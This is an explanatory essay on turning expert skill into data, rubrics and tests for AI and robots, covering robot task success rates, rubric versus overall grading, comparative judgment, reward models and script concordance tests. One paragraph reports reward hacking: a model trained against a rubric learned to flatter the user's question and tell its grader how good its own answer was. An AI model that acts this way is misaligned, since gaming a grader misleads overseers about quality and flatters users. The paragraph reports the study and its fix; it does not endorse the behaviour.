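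Results vary much more between individual tasks. The figures below for the new model come from another Chinese outlet, 智东西, in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Those for the previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, come from Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The last column is a rough assessment of each task, not a measurement.

| Task | Model | Success rate | What the robot has to judge |
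|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a toolbox lid | 2.5 | 93% | Where the lid is and whether it has shut |
| Taking down a hanging mug | 2.5 | 75% | How the handle comes free |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 2.5 | 52% | The pressure and angle of the brush as the rubbish moves |
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 2 | 92% | When the bulb is loose |
| Precise insertion with a two-fingered gripper | 2 | 89.6% | Whether the parts line up |
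| Tying a rubbish bag | 2 | 44% | How soft plastic bends and how tight the knot is |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 2 | 36% | Whether the thread has caught and when to stop |

The light bulb is the most interesting case because the robot used the same hands to screw it in and take it out. People start a thread mostly by feel, so a weak sense of touch might explain the gap. But screwing a bulb in also requires more accurate positioning than taking one out, and the two success rates can't distinguish between these explanations. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* described the previous version as still slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks. The newer model raised the success rate from 0 to 93 per cent on toolbox lids and from 0 to 52 per cent on sweeping.

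Human demonstrations account for only part of this. Google DeepMind also uses a general model, Gemini 4 Argon, to generate simulated training data and analyse why the robots fail.

The surgical robot depended much more directly on recordings. Kim and colleagues collected about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders, an average of up to 600 per organ, so most must show small parts of the job. The robot then successfully clipped and cut the tubes and vessels of all eight gallbladders in a test, without human help. These gallbladders were outside the body and had not been used in training. A robot with a true success rate of 69 per cent would succeed on all eight about one time in twenty, so this robot could still fail fairly often.

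The task needs visual judgment. At one point the robot was about to clip two tubes at once, and the part of the system that issues instructions corrected it. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that the robot also coped with a changed starting position and dyes that imitated blood. Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, called the work a proof of concept. An organ on a bench doesn't bleed or move with the patient's breathing, and the system covers only the clipping and cutting steps of the operation.

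It is less clear whose skill the robot learned. The trade publication Electronics360 says the robot learned from videos of Johns Hopkins surgeons and worked more slowly than a surgeon but with comparable results. The project's web page for *SRT-H* (2025), however, calls the person who staged the recovery demonstrations a "data collector". This part of the operation may need less surgical expertise than it seems to, if a trained engineer can supply much of the data, or the data may be missing something that only a surgeon would do. Eight gallbladders are too few to tell which is true.

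### What interviews can add to data collection

Interviews may be more useful for deciding what to record than for replacing the recording, especially for rare incidents. If a fault in the clay spoils one pot in 200, filming 500 pots will catch it two or three times, and a model will learn little from so few examples. A potter who remembers the fault can explain how to cause it, and the builder can then film it 50 times in an afternoon. CDM interviews should be good at finding such faults.

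A staged failure should probably start at an early stage, as the Cincinnati sepsis scenarios did. If every recording begins with the pot already collapsing, the model may learn to limit the damage but not to recognize the signs that would have let it prevent the collapse.

Interviews with experts are a poor guide to mistakes that only a robot would make. A pottery robot might lose hold of the clay because its vision system misidentified a reflection as the rim, but potters won't mention this because it doesn't happen to them. Running the robot and asking the expert for corrections will reveal such failures, but far fewer of those that depend on an unusual batch of clay the robot hasn't yet encountered. The two methods cover different risks, so a builder with a limited budget should decide which kind is more likely to cause trouble.

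Builders can also use cues from interviews to choose sensors, even when the expert can't describe the cue. "Look of the baby" is nearly useless in a rubric, but it is enough for a builder to choose a camera with good colour, keep the light steady and film the whole baby. If a potter can say only that the clay "feels short", video alone probably won't be enough.

The builder can easily check whether the sensors have captured enough by playing the recording back to the experts some weeks later and asking them to judge the clay from that alone. If they could tell by hand that the clay was ready but can't tell from the recording, the recording may lack the cue. Their failure doesn't prove this, though, because a model may be able to use detail in the data that people can't.

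A CDM timeline would also help with annotation. Ego-Exo4D's experts commented wherever they saw something worth saying, but a few careful notes at the timeline's turning points may be more useful than continuous commentary. Marking a turning point is safer than recording the reason for it, because a model that learns to follow a false reason would perform worse than one given no reason.

An experiment could test whether planning recordings from CTA interviews improves a robot. A builder could spend the same number of hours on two sets of recordings by the same experts, one planned from the interviews and the other from an engineer's reading of the manual, and train an identical model on each. The test cases would have to come from another source, such as a fault log from a different workshop, because cases taken from the interviews would favor the model whose recordings were planned from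 them.

### Practice with a measure of success

A robot can also improve by practising, and its builder then needs a measure of success rather than a description of the skill. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence, which develops general models for robots, combine practice with demonstrations and corrections.

They first trained a model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. The robot then tried a particular job, and each attempt was labelled with its outcome. Sometimes an expert took over by remote control to correct a mistake. From all this data, the researchers trained a second model, the value function, to estimate how many steps remain before the job is done. They used it to work out the advantage of each action:

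advantage = value afterwards − value before − steps used

Value here is minus the number of steps left. Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and the value function estimates 100 steps to go. If the estimate is 80 ten steps later, the advantage is −80 + 100 − 10 = 10, so the robot did better than expected. If the shirt slipped and the estimate rose to 120, the advantage is −30. The researchers trained the robot's model on both good and bad actions, labeled as such, and then had it produce good ones.

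On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the amount of work the robot did and roughly halved its failures. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes for use in a real factory. The improvement came from practice and expert corrections together, so it doesn't show that practice can replace the expert.

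The equations in Goldberg's study beat most of the psychologists they copied because they left out the psychologists' random errors. Amin and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they say that imitation can at best match the demonstrations. But averaging away errors has limits, and a robot that practises can find a better method that no demonstrator tried and learn things that nobody knows.

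Practice works best where success is obvious and failure has minor consequences. A robot centring clay could try hundreds of times a day and measure the wobble after each attempt. Glazing would be slower to learn because the result appears only after firing. Nobody would let a surgical robot learn from its failures on patients. The measure of success also has to include what people care about. If a label records only whether the robot finished making an espresso, the robot could practise for a year without learning anything about how the coffee tastes.

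For taste or beauty, the score has to come from people. A common approach is to ask them which of two attempts is better, train a model to predict their answers, and use that model to score the robot. Causal confusion can arise again here. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which the learned model rewarded the wrong features, even after large numbers of comparisons. If a master potter's favourite bowls all happened to be blue, the model might reward the colour, and the robot would learn to make bowls blue without making them better.

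## Rubrics and overall judgments of quality

People who judge skill or taste can score work with a rubric, such as a checklist, or give it an overall rating. Medical educators have compared the two methods for decades because they have to decide which trainees are ready to treat patients.

### Checklists and overall ratings in medicine

In 1996, Regehr and colleagues gave 53 surgical residents an exam with eight stations. At each one, the resident had 15 minutes to perform a procedure on a bench model while two surgeons watched. One surgeon filled in a checklist for that procedure and then a global rating scale, which asks for broad judgments that apply to any operation. The other used only the global scale.

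Residents' scores were more consistent from station to station on the global scale than on the checklist. The global scale's reliability was 0.85 when surgeons used it alone and 0.89 when they filled in the checklist first, compared with 0.79 for the checklist. The formula for averaging repeated ratings implies that an exam scored by checklist would need about 12 stations to reach 0.85.

The checklist scores accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in the residents' level of training. Adding the same surgeons' global ratings raised this to 71 per cent, so the surgeons had apparently noticed signs of experience that the checklist did not cover. The pattern was much the same when the scores were used to predict independent evaluations of the finished operations, which makes it less likely that the surgeons had simply recognised the senior residents and marked them up.

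Later research has been more favorable to checklists. A 2015 systematic review pooled the results of 45 simulation studies that had used both formats.

| Measure | Checklist | Global rating |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Consistency between items on the form | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Consistency between stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Raters agreed with each other about equally well on both forms. The two scores correlated at 0.76, which is close to the highest correlation to be expected given how much raters disagree on each form. But if the same examiner fills in both forms, one impression of the trainee can influence both scores and raise the correlation.

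The 0.92 may not be a point in favour of global scales, because examiners may be forming one opinion and writing it down several times. An AI developer who buys ratings on six separate qualities could get little more information than one overall score would provide.

Wood and Pugh tested the common belief that checklists can't detect growing expertise, which they trace mainly to one study with two psychiatry stations. They compared checklist scores with ratings from 27 exam stations taken by internal medicine residents in their first four years. Both rose equally with training at 13 stations, and at just one station ratings rose but checklist scores did not.

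How a checklist is written seems to matter a good deal. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, the checklist was the least reliable of three formats, and its scores correlated at only 0.19 with an overall rating of the same performances. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 doctors doing heart ultrasound, the checklist was more reliable than the overall rating, and both separated skill levels. Examiners scored each item on this checklist from one to five instead of ticking it or leaving it blank, so they could record how well the doctor had done each thing, which is part of what an overall rating judges.

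The sepsis simulations in Cincinnati, where the holistic rating seemed to do better than the checklist, are part of this mixed record. Overall, the record suggests that a good checklist captures most of what examiners see in trainees. It offers less evidence about masters, since most of these studies compared people at different stages of training.

### From interviews to a scoring tool

CTA is one way to write a better checklist. Zupanc, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues (2015), in *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques*, recorded 20 endoscopists thinking aloud during real procedures and interviewed nine of them over the video. They derived a list of 27 components of competence. Some of what the doctors said was about touch. One described how, as a loop in the scope comes out, the tension suddenly goes and "it goes clunk", which tells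 trainees who have never felt this what to expect.

An examiner watching from across the room can't feel it, so it would make a poor checklist item. Much of what an interview recovers drops out at this stage for various reasons. Zupanc and colleagues describe an earlier project in which interviews with 27 surgeons about skills such as teamwork produced a list of 150 skills, which the researchers reduced to 14 for the final scheme.

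Two surgical societies, one European (EAES) and one American (SAGES), have now agreed on a standard procedure for getting from interviews to a score. Campioni-Norman, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools*, set it out in detail:

1. Two to four expert surgeons watch videos of the operation and break it into phases and steps.
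2. Interviewers take typically more than 15 experts through the steps, asking for examples of good and bad performance, errors they have made or seen, and the step that matters most to the patient.
3. The experts vote over several rounds on whether each step is mandatory, optional or prohibited, usually until 70 per cent agree.
4. A much larger group, nearly 200 surgeons in one earlier project, rates the importance and difficulty of each step and the seriousness of each error. A committee sets a cut-off for what goes in.
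5. The committee writes a form that scores each area of competence from one to four, with a description of the behaviour that earns each score.
6. Five to seven people try the form on videos, thinking aloud as they score, and the committee rewrites whatever they disagree about.
7. New raters practise on reference videos with agreed scores, and someone checks regularly that they still agree.

Developing a tool would take 16 to 20 months before rater training begins, based on the time allowed for each stage. The societies plan to try the procedure first on keyhole repair of groin hernias, so it has no results yet.

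The votes work well for removing a theory that only one surgeon holds, but they are also likely to remove a cue that only a few experts have noticed, because the average surgeon will rate it unimportant. An AI builder using this procedure should keep the discarded items, since a cue that one expert in ten mentions may be either wrong or the most valuable thing in the interviews.

Raters can apply a written description such as "gentle handling of tissue" only after watching several reference videos that experts scored as a two and several that they scored as a three. Like the iced mannequin in Cincinnati, the videos contain judgments that nobody has put into words, so a developer who gives an AI grader only the written form would lose them.

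Campioni-Norman and colleagues want their tools to be ready for automated scoring and recommend putting AI specialists on the committee. They acknowledge that turning qualitative judgments of surgery into numbers a computer can use is still a central difficulty.

### Sadler's argument against preset criteria

The education researcher Royce Sadler thinks no such procedure could fully succeed for complex work. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, discusses open-ended tasks such as essays, designs and performances, where two very different pieces can be equally good. He excludes work whose quality consists entirely of measurable results, such as how efficiently a solution runs. He claims that even markers who never made a mistake would often give a different grade when adding up criteria than when judging the work as a whole, and that the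 overall judgment would be more accurate.

Published rubrics for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler once collected more than 50 from such rubrics and could have found more. Any usable rubric therefore covers only a sample of the possible criteria, and some pieces will be good for reasons it leaves out.

Adding more criteria is also difficult because criteria overlap. A marker who has scored "coherence", for example, may have nothing left to assess under "structure". Some qualities can't be listed because, for the reasons Polanyi gave, people can't put them into words.

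Adding weighted rubric scores lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, but an expert may give a chair that collapses no credit for its finish. A weighted sum also leaves out the effects of combinations of qualities. Six criteria can form 15 pairs and 42 larger groups, and the effect of any of these could determine how good a particular piece is.

Some of these premises are stronger than others. A rubric can handle the collapsing chair by making stability a condition of passing. Combinations of criteria may matter less than they seem to, because weighted sums have predicted expert judgments well even when the correct answers followed a different rule. Criteria that are missing or can't be stated are a harder problem, because no scoring rule can use information that nobody recorded.

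Sadler offers a useful test of whether a list of criteria is good enough. Experts try to find or make an outstanding piece that doesn't excel on every criterion, then try to make a mediocre piece that is strong on every criterion. If they can do either, the list has not captured quality.

His evidence comes largely from conversations with academics. Many told him that they first form an overall view of a piece, then adjust the criterion scores until the total matches it. Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, reviewed 27 publications that criticise rubrics and found that, with a few exceptions, the evidence was neither direct nor strong. Several critics relied on anecdotes or their own experience. That is a fair criticism of claims about how often the problem occurs, but it doesn't address the logic of the sampling argument.

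The main argument for criteria is that they help the person being judged. Students who know the criteria in advance can aim at them, see how they got their grade and learn what to fix. *Using rubrics for formative purposes* (Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues, 2025) found that in the most successful uses of rubrics, teachers explained the rubric and how to use it, and students revised their work after getting feedback or assessing themselves. The teaching article *Revitalising rubrics* even claims that most of the objections disappear when rubrics are used for feedback instead of final grades.

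Overall judgment also has well-known faults, which Sadler lists. A mediocre essay gets a lower mark after a run of brilliant ones. Markers grow harsher or more lenient as they tire, and they may favour students they like. Sadler also admits that no independent measure can show which grade is correct, which makes his central claim difficult to test.

### Comparing two pieces at a time

Comparative judgment removes some of these faults while keeping the overall verdict. A judge sees two pieces of work and says only which is better. A harsh judge and a lenient one can still choose the same winner, so the difference in their standards cancels out. The psychologist Louis Thurstone developed the method in the 1920s to measure perceptions and attitudes, and Alastair Pollitt brought it into exam research in the 1990s.

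A statistical model turns the choices into a scale. Each piece gets a value for its quality, and the chance that piece A beats piece B depends on the gap between their values a and b:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

If bakers compare the same two loaves ten times and prefer the first eight times, the best-fitting gap between the loaves' values is ln(8/2), or about 1.4. With hundreds of pieces, a computer finds the values that make the judges' combined choices most probable. Whitehouse and Pollitt, in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, describe using this model to rank exam candidates' work.

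| Gap in quality | Chance that the better piece wins | Information from one comparison, relative to an even match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.67 | 66% | 90% |
| 1 | 73% | 79% |
| 2 | 88% | 42% |
| 3 | 95% | 18% |

Comparing a master's pot with a beginner's is wasteful, as the last column shows. The result is predictable, so it adds little information about where either pot belongs on the scale. Adaptive comparative judgment uses the results so far to choose pairs that are closer in quality.

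Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, describes the first full trial of ACJ, on 357 design and technology portfolios from 17 schools. Each portfolio contained seven hours of studio work, with drawings, photographs, video and sound. Twenty-eight judges made 3,416 comparisons, or about 19 per portfolio and less than 6 per cent of the possible pairs. After early rounds arranged like a chess tournament, the software aimed for a gap of 0.67 between paired portfolios, which judges could manage and which lost little information.

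The developers of adaptive comparative judgment reported reliabilities typically above 0.93, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for conventional marking. Their measure, scale separation reliability, estimates how much of the spread in the values reflects real differences rather than error. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, simulated the method and showed that choosing pairs adaptively can inflate this measure substantially. They got reliabilities above 0.8 from random data.

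Coin tosses illustrate how that could happen. If the judges of the 357 portfolios had tossed coins, about 22 portfolios would have won all of their first four rounds. The software would then have compared those mostly with other lucky winners, and seldom with ordinary portfolios, although those comparisons could have revealed that the wins were luck. A later study used both adaptive and non-adaptive pairing. The non-adaptive scale had a reliability of 0.72, yet it agreed slightly better with outside measures than the adaptive scale did.

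Kimbell, who led the original project, reports that the software company has since changed its algorithm to solve the problem. Choosing the pairs at random is probably simplest for a new project. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (2025) analysed 101 datasets and found that ten comparisons per piece are generally enough. It also concludes that the reliability figure is a reasonable stand-in for agreement between judges, but advises researchers to require 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. A builder who wants a more direct check can split the judges into two groups at random, build a scale from each group's choices and see how well the scales agree, which they would not do if the judges had chosen at random.

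High agreement still doesn't mean that the judges are right. Most of the portfolio judges taught at the schools in the trial, so they may have shared some blind spots. The method also ranks pieces without showing whether any is good, unless someone adds a few pieces of known standard to the pool. And it doesn't show the maker of the losing piece what to improve.

### Reward models and rubrics for AI

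AI developers use the same formula to train reward models, which predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. A neural network gives each output a score, r, and training adjusts the network to reduce

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^(−(r(preferred) − r(other))))]

If the network scores the preferred answer 2 and the other 1, it gives the preferred answer a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, and the loss is 0.31. If it reverses the scores, the loss is 1.31.

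Comparative judgment assigns values to particular pieces that people have looked at. A reward model has to score outputs that nobody has compared, so it can end up rewarding bowls for being blue rather than for being good. Its scores also don't show why one answer rated higher than another, which makes its mistakes hard to find. Partly for this reason, developers have returned to written criteria.

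HealthBench, which Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, is a prominent example of grading by rubric. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 doctors helped to write the criteria for grading a model's reply to each. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A language model checks which criteria the reply meets, and the score is the reply's total points divided by the maximum possible. Suppose a parent asks about a feverish baby, and the rubric gives 10 points for urging immediate medical care, 5 for asking the baby's age and −8 for suggesting an unsafe dose. A reply that urges immediate care but also suggests the unsafe dose scores (10 − 8) / 15, or 13 per cent.

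The example shows why Sadler objects to this kind of arithmetic, since a dangerous reply still earns credit. But HealthBench avoids part of the sampling problem he describes, because its doctors wrote criteria for each conversation instead of one list for medical advice in general. A criterion that matters in one case in a thousand can appear in that case's rubric.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses such lists for training. A language model writes a rubric for each practice question, guided by an expert's answer or a strong reference answer. A second model then grades the trainee model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers tried adding up the weighted criteria, and also tried showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall score. The second method did at least as well, which fits Sadler's view that criteria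 work better as a guide to judgment than as items to add up.

On medical questions, the best method scored roughly 30 per cent higher, in relative terms, than training with a grader that had no rubric. However, the test, HealthBench, is also scored by rubric, so the gain may partly reflect skill at satisfying rubrics. Rubrics written with a reference answer also trained better models than rubrics written without one. A model working alone can list what textbooks say a good answer contains, so an expert's contribution is more likely to be an important point that looks minor.

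Writing the criteria before seeing any work is a weakness, whoever writes them. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool for checking the output of language models. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but as they graded, they added criteria for mistakes they hadn't imagined and reinterpreted old ones to fit what the model produced. The researchers called this criteria drift. The models were primitive by today's standards, but the finding is about people, and it closely matches what Sadler's markers told him about criteria that emerge only during grading. The sensible response is to have experts grade a batch of real outputs, revise the rubric, and then regrade the early outputs.

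Training a model on a rubric makes any gap in the rubric more serious. A student might occasionally meet every criterion with a dull essay by accident, but a model in training makes thousands of attempts, and the process reinforces whatever scores well. The model will therefore tend to produce work like the pieces in Sadler's second test, which are strong on every criterion and still mediocre. Developers call this reward hacking. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) report that their model learned to open by praising the user's question and to tell the grader how good its own answer was. They corrected both habits by adding criteria that penalised them, which they could do only after noticing the habits.

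Training against a rubric especially endangers knowledge that experts can't put into words. If the rubric doesn't mention whatever makes a potter's rims feel right, a robot could lose that quality while its score goes up. The best protection is probably to have experts compare outputs from before and after training without seeing the rubric. If the score has risen but the experts prefer the earlier outputs, training has gone too far.

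### Judging a loaf

A bakery training or testing a bread-making robot could combine all these methods, because different qualities of a loaf require different methods.

| Quality | How to specify it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, salt content, temperature at the centre | Written limits | Instruments can settle it |
| Crust colour, size of the holes | Photographs or samples for each grade | "Golden brown" covers a wide range |
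| How the loaf springs back when pressed | A good loaf from the same day, to press alongside it | A photograph doesn't record it |
| Whether crust, crumb and flavour suit one another | A baker's choice between two loaves | It depends on the combination |

Anything that falls outside the written limits should fail, since good flavour doesn't make up for a raw centre. Samples give newcomers something to match when a word is vague, and a camera system can learn to match them too if the lighting stays the same. An engineer might later replace the pressing test with a gauge, once someone has checked that its readings agree with the bakers' judgments by hand.

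Bakers' comparisons take the most effort, so they are best saved for loaves that have passed everything else. Because bread goes stale, a baker can't fairly compare Tuesday's loaf with Friday's. The bakery could instead bake a standard loaf to the same recipe every day and compare the others with it. If the standard loaf has a value of 0, a robot's loaf with a value of 1.2 should win about 77 per cent of their comparisons. The standard will vary a little from day to day, so a few batches should also include loaves from a second trusted recipe. Bakers should judge some pairs twice, since experts can be inconsistent with themselves.

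The comparisons can also improve the written list. The most useful pairs are loaves that score the same on every written criterion but that nearly all the bakers rank the same way. An interviewer can show a baker such a pair and ask how the loaves differ and what an apprentice would miss. If several bakers say that the losing loaf has a thicker crust, the bakery can bake two batches that differ only in crust thickness and see whether the bakers prefer the thinner one. If they do, the bakery can add crust thickness to the list, with a measurement. If they don't, or if the bakers agree on the winner but can't say why, the bakery should leave that part of the score to comparisons.

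## Tests of AI against expert judgment

When bakers agree on the better of two loaves but can't say why, a test builder can still use their agreement as an answer key. The builder shows a panel of experts a case, collects each expert's answer separately, and scores an AI system by how closely its answers match theirs.

### Script concordance tests

Medical schools have long compared students' judgment with experts' using script concordance tests, in which students judge how new information should change a doctor's mind. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) explains how to write them. Each question describes a patient, suggests a diagnosis or treatment, and adds a finding. The student rates the finding's effect from −2 (the diagnosis becomes very unlikely) to +2 (very likely), with 0 for no effect. The writers deliberately choose uncertain cases, so experts often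 disagree about them. Between 10 and 20 experienced doctors take the test alone, and their answers are used as the scoring key.

The credit for an answer is the number of experts who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. If six of ten experts choose +1, three choose 0 and one chooses +2, those answers receive credits of 1, 1/2 and 1/6.

| Answer | Experts who chose it | Credit |
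|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| +1 | 6 | 6/6 = 1 |
| +2 | 1 | 1/6 = 0.17 |

A student's score is the average credit over all the questions, as a percentage. Full marks are an unrealistic standard, because the ten experts themselves would average only 0.77 on this question (0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17). A system that always predicted the most popular answer would score 100 per cent, more than any expert who ever disagreed with the majority, without necessarily being a better doctor.

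The scoring rule can also give full credit to contradictory answers. If five experts choose −1 and five choose +1, both answers earn full credit and 0 earns nothing. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test*, found logical inconsistencies in keys of this kind and concluded that they could not recommend the method. They added that research on the tests' reliability had mostly ignored how much scores would change with a different panel, and that students can raise their scores by avoiding extreme answers, which earn less credit on average.

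Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, used three real tests with at least 15 experts each to check how well someone could score by answering 0 to every question. On the radiation oncology test, this strategy would have scored 52.2 per cent, slightly more than the medical students' average of 51.6 per cent. It would have scored 53.2 per cent on the neurology test and 51.7 per cent on the surgery test, where real candidates averaged about 68 per cent. Removing most of the questions whose most popular answer was 0 would defeat the strategy, but those questions test whether a doctor can recognise irrelevant information, a useful skill that language models seem to have lacked.

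In 2025, Liam McCoy and colleagues published the scores of ten language models on 750 of these questions from ten tests. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 did best with 67.8 per cent, and a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.1 per cent. The models matched or beat medical students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or fully qualified doctors. Models trained to reason step by step chose the extreme answers too often. An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, had already found that the reasoning model o1-preview scored 58.5 per cent, lower than GPT-4o's 63.6 per cent.

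Some of this gap may come from the scoring rule, which penalises anyone who favours extreme answers, but the rule can't explain all of it. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that the models treated irrelevant details as important about 90 per cent of the time. The study included none of today's leading models, which may well do better.

A later study, *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios*, compared models with the St. Gallen 2025 panel of breast cancer specialists. The models' first choice agreed with the panel on 54 to 64 per cent of questions. When the researchers counted the top two choices and left out yes-or-no questions, agreement rose to between 77 and 89 per cent. Some of that rise is automatic, because counting two choices gives more chances to match, but it suggests that many of the disagreements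 were between options that specialists also found close.

### Rankings and reasons

ShadowBox, a training method, collects more from each expert. *Into the light* traces it to a 2008 master's thesis by Neil Hintze, a retired battalion chief in the New York fire department, who then developed it with Gary Klein, one of the developers of CDM. A trainee works through a realistic scenario, stopping at several decision points to rank the options and write down why. In *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, Klein and Borders (2016) describe how Hintze had a panel of experts rank the same options and explain their choices. The trainee then reads the panel's ranking and reasons and thinks about what the experts noticed that the trainee had missed.

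An AI system could take the same exercise, and a builder could score its ranking with Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of options and d is the difference between an option's positions in the two rankings. With four options, ρ is 0.8 whether the system swaps the panel's top two or its bottom two. Only swapping the top two would change what a fire crew did, so it would be sensible to report separately whether the system's first choice matches the panel's.

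The panel's reasons are valuable for teaching but are a poor standard for grading an AI system's reasons, because experts can be wrong about why they made a quick judgment. A system that gives the same ranking for a different reason may have the better explanation. The panel's reasons are more useful for checking the questions. If three experts pick an option because they think the fire is in the basement, and three others pick it because they think the fire is in the roof, the scenario is probably unclear.

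Relying on written reasons also limits the method to what experts can put into words. A video tool from the company that sells ShadowBox partly avoids this. ShadowBox's *Strengthening Cognitive Skills* describes how trainees mark the cues they notice on the video itself, then compare their marks with an expert panel's. The experts also add comments, but a mark shows where they were looking even if the comment is vague.

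### Marking safe and dangerous tissue

Gallbladder surgery is the clearest example of cognitive task analysis (CTA) leading to AI data. In keyhole gallbladder surgery, the surgeon has to cut the small duct that drains the gallbladder without injuring the main bile duct nearby. In 2015, the surgeon Amin Madani and colleagues published a CTA of the operation, based partly on interviews with experts about how they dissect safely.

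Surgeons can easily state some of what they know about where to cut when removing a gallbladder. One guideline is to start on the front side of Rouvière's sulcus, a groove in the liver. But surgeons still have to find the landmarks in patients whose tissue may be swollen, scarred or bleeding. *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* covers an early system that learned from 99 videos to find four landmarks. The researchers had excluded operations with severe inflammation, bleeding or poorly visible landmarks, but the system's average precision was still only 7 per cent for the gallbladder's duct and 32 per cent for the main bile duct.

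Madani's group asked surgeons to mark where they would and would not cut. *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy* describes the procedure:

1. The researchers collected 290 videos from American and European hospitals and took ten still frames from each, all from before the surgeon clipped and cut the duct.
2. Three expert surgeons marked the organs they could see, a safe area for dissection ("Go") and an unsafe one ("No-Go").
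3. A fourth surgeon, a specialist in liver and gallbladder surgery, reviewed the marks.
4. The researchers trained a model, GoNoGoNet, to label each pixel of a new frame in the same way.

The Go zone lay close to the lower edge of the gallbladder, and the No-Go zone lay deeper, towards the main duct and blood vessels. The interviews helped establish that experts think about the operation in terms of safe and dangerous areas. The surgeons' marks recorded where those areas were in patients with different anatomy, so no surgeon had to explain the boundary between them.

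A common measure of agreement for such images is the Dice score:

Dice = 2 × shared area / (area marked by the model + area marked by the surgeons)

The Dice score is 0 when two areas don't overlap and 1 when they are identical. If both areas are the same size, a score of 0.7 means that 70 per cent of each lies inside the other. Madani and colleagues reported scores of 0.70 for a model's Go zones and 0.83 for its No-Go zones. In 2022, Laplante and colleagues compared the model with a panel of six surgeons on 47 new frames and found scores of 0.58 for Go zones and 0.80 for No-Go zones. The model agreed more with the surgeons about where not to cut than about where to cut. Whether 0.58 is poor depends on how well the surgeons' own Go zones matched one another, because a model can hardly be expected to match a panel much better than another surgeon would.

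These scores measure how closely the model agrees with surgeons, but not whether it would make surgery safer for patients. A stronger test would compare operations in which the bile duct was injured with operations in which the patient was unharmed, and check whether surgeons spent more time cutting inside the model's No-Go zone in the first group.

Other researchers showed such zones to trainees. In *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, five trainee surgeons answered ten questions about where to start cutting. They got 58 per cent right on ordinary videos and 90 per cent on videos with the AI's markings. This shows that trainees can read the markings, but not that they learned to see the landmarks themselves, since the markings nearly gave them the answer.

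### Questions about skilled physical work

In *Ego-EXTRA*, Ragusa, Mazzamuto and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could help someone through a whole job. They recorded 50 hours of video of 33 trainees repairing bicycles, cooking, baking and assembling things. Each trainee wore camera glasses and earbuds, while one of four experts watched the video in another room and gave advice, playing the part of an AI assistant. In some sessions the expert spoke freely, and in most of the others the expert only answered questions or stepped in to prevent a mistake or an accident.

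Unlike Ego-Exo4D, whose experts commented after the event, this arrangement records trainees' questions, which show what a beginner needs to know at that moment. A language model turned the conversations into multiple-choice questions and wrote four wrong answers for each. Human reviewers rejected about a quarter of the questions as irrelevant or badly formed, and a second check against the video removed 28 per cent, leaving more than 15,000.

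| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| People (a sample of 217 questions) | 89.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 33.1% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 31.1% |
| LLaVA Video | 28.6% |
| Guessing | 20% |
| MiniGPT4-video | 10.7% |

These scores are weak evidence of what AI can do now. The four models tested are all open, and none was a leading model even when the dataset came out in December 2025. For each question, the models received eight frames from the preceding five seconds. The best model scored lower with longer clips, perhaps because the eight frames were then further apart.

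It is also unclear how much expertise the test requires. Trainees often asked questions such as "Does this go here?", which someone with good eyesight and common sense may be able to answer. If the people who scored 89.7 per cent were not bakers or bicycle mechanics, the test mainly measures whether a system can follow what is happening. Like the Ego-Exo4D commentators, the experts worked only from a screen, so they could not use touch.

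In another kind of test, an AI system rates how skilled someone is. For *Decoding surgical skill*, two senior surgeons watched gallbladder operations and scored them on a standard scale. The researchers trained them until they agreed well enough, then used their scores to sort surgeons into levels for an AI to predict. The top level consisted of the highest scorers in that group, so whether a surgeon counts as "top" depends on who else took part. Training the raters makes the labels more consistent, but it may also remove disagreement worth knowing about.

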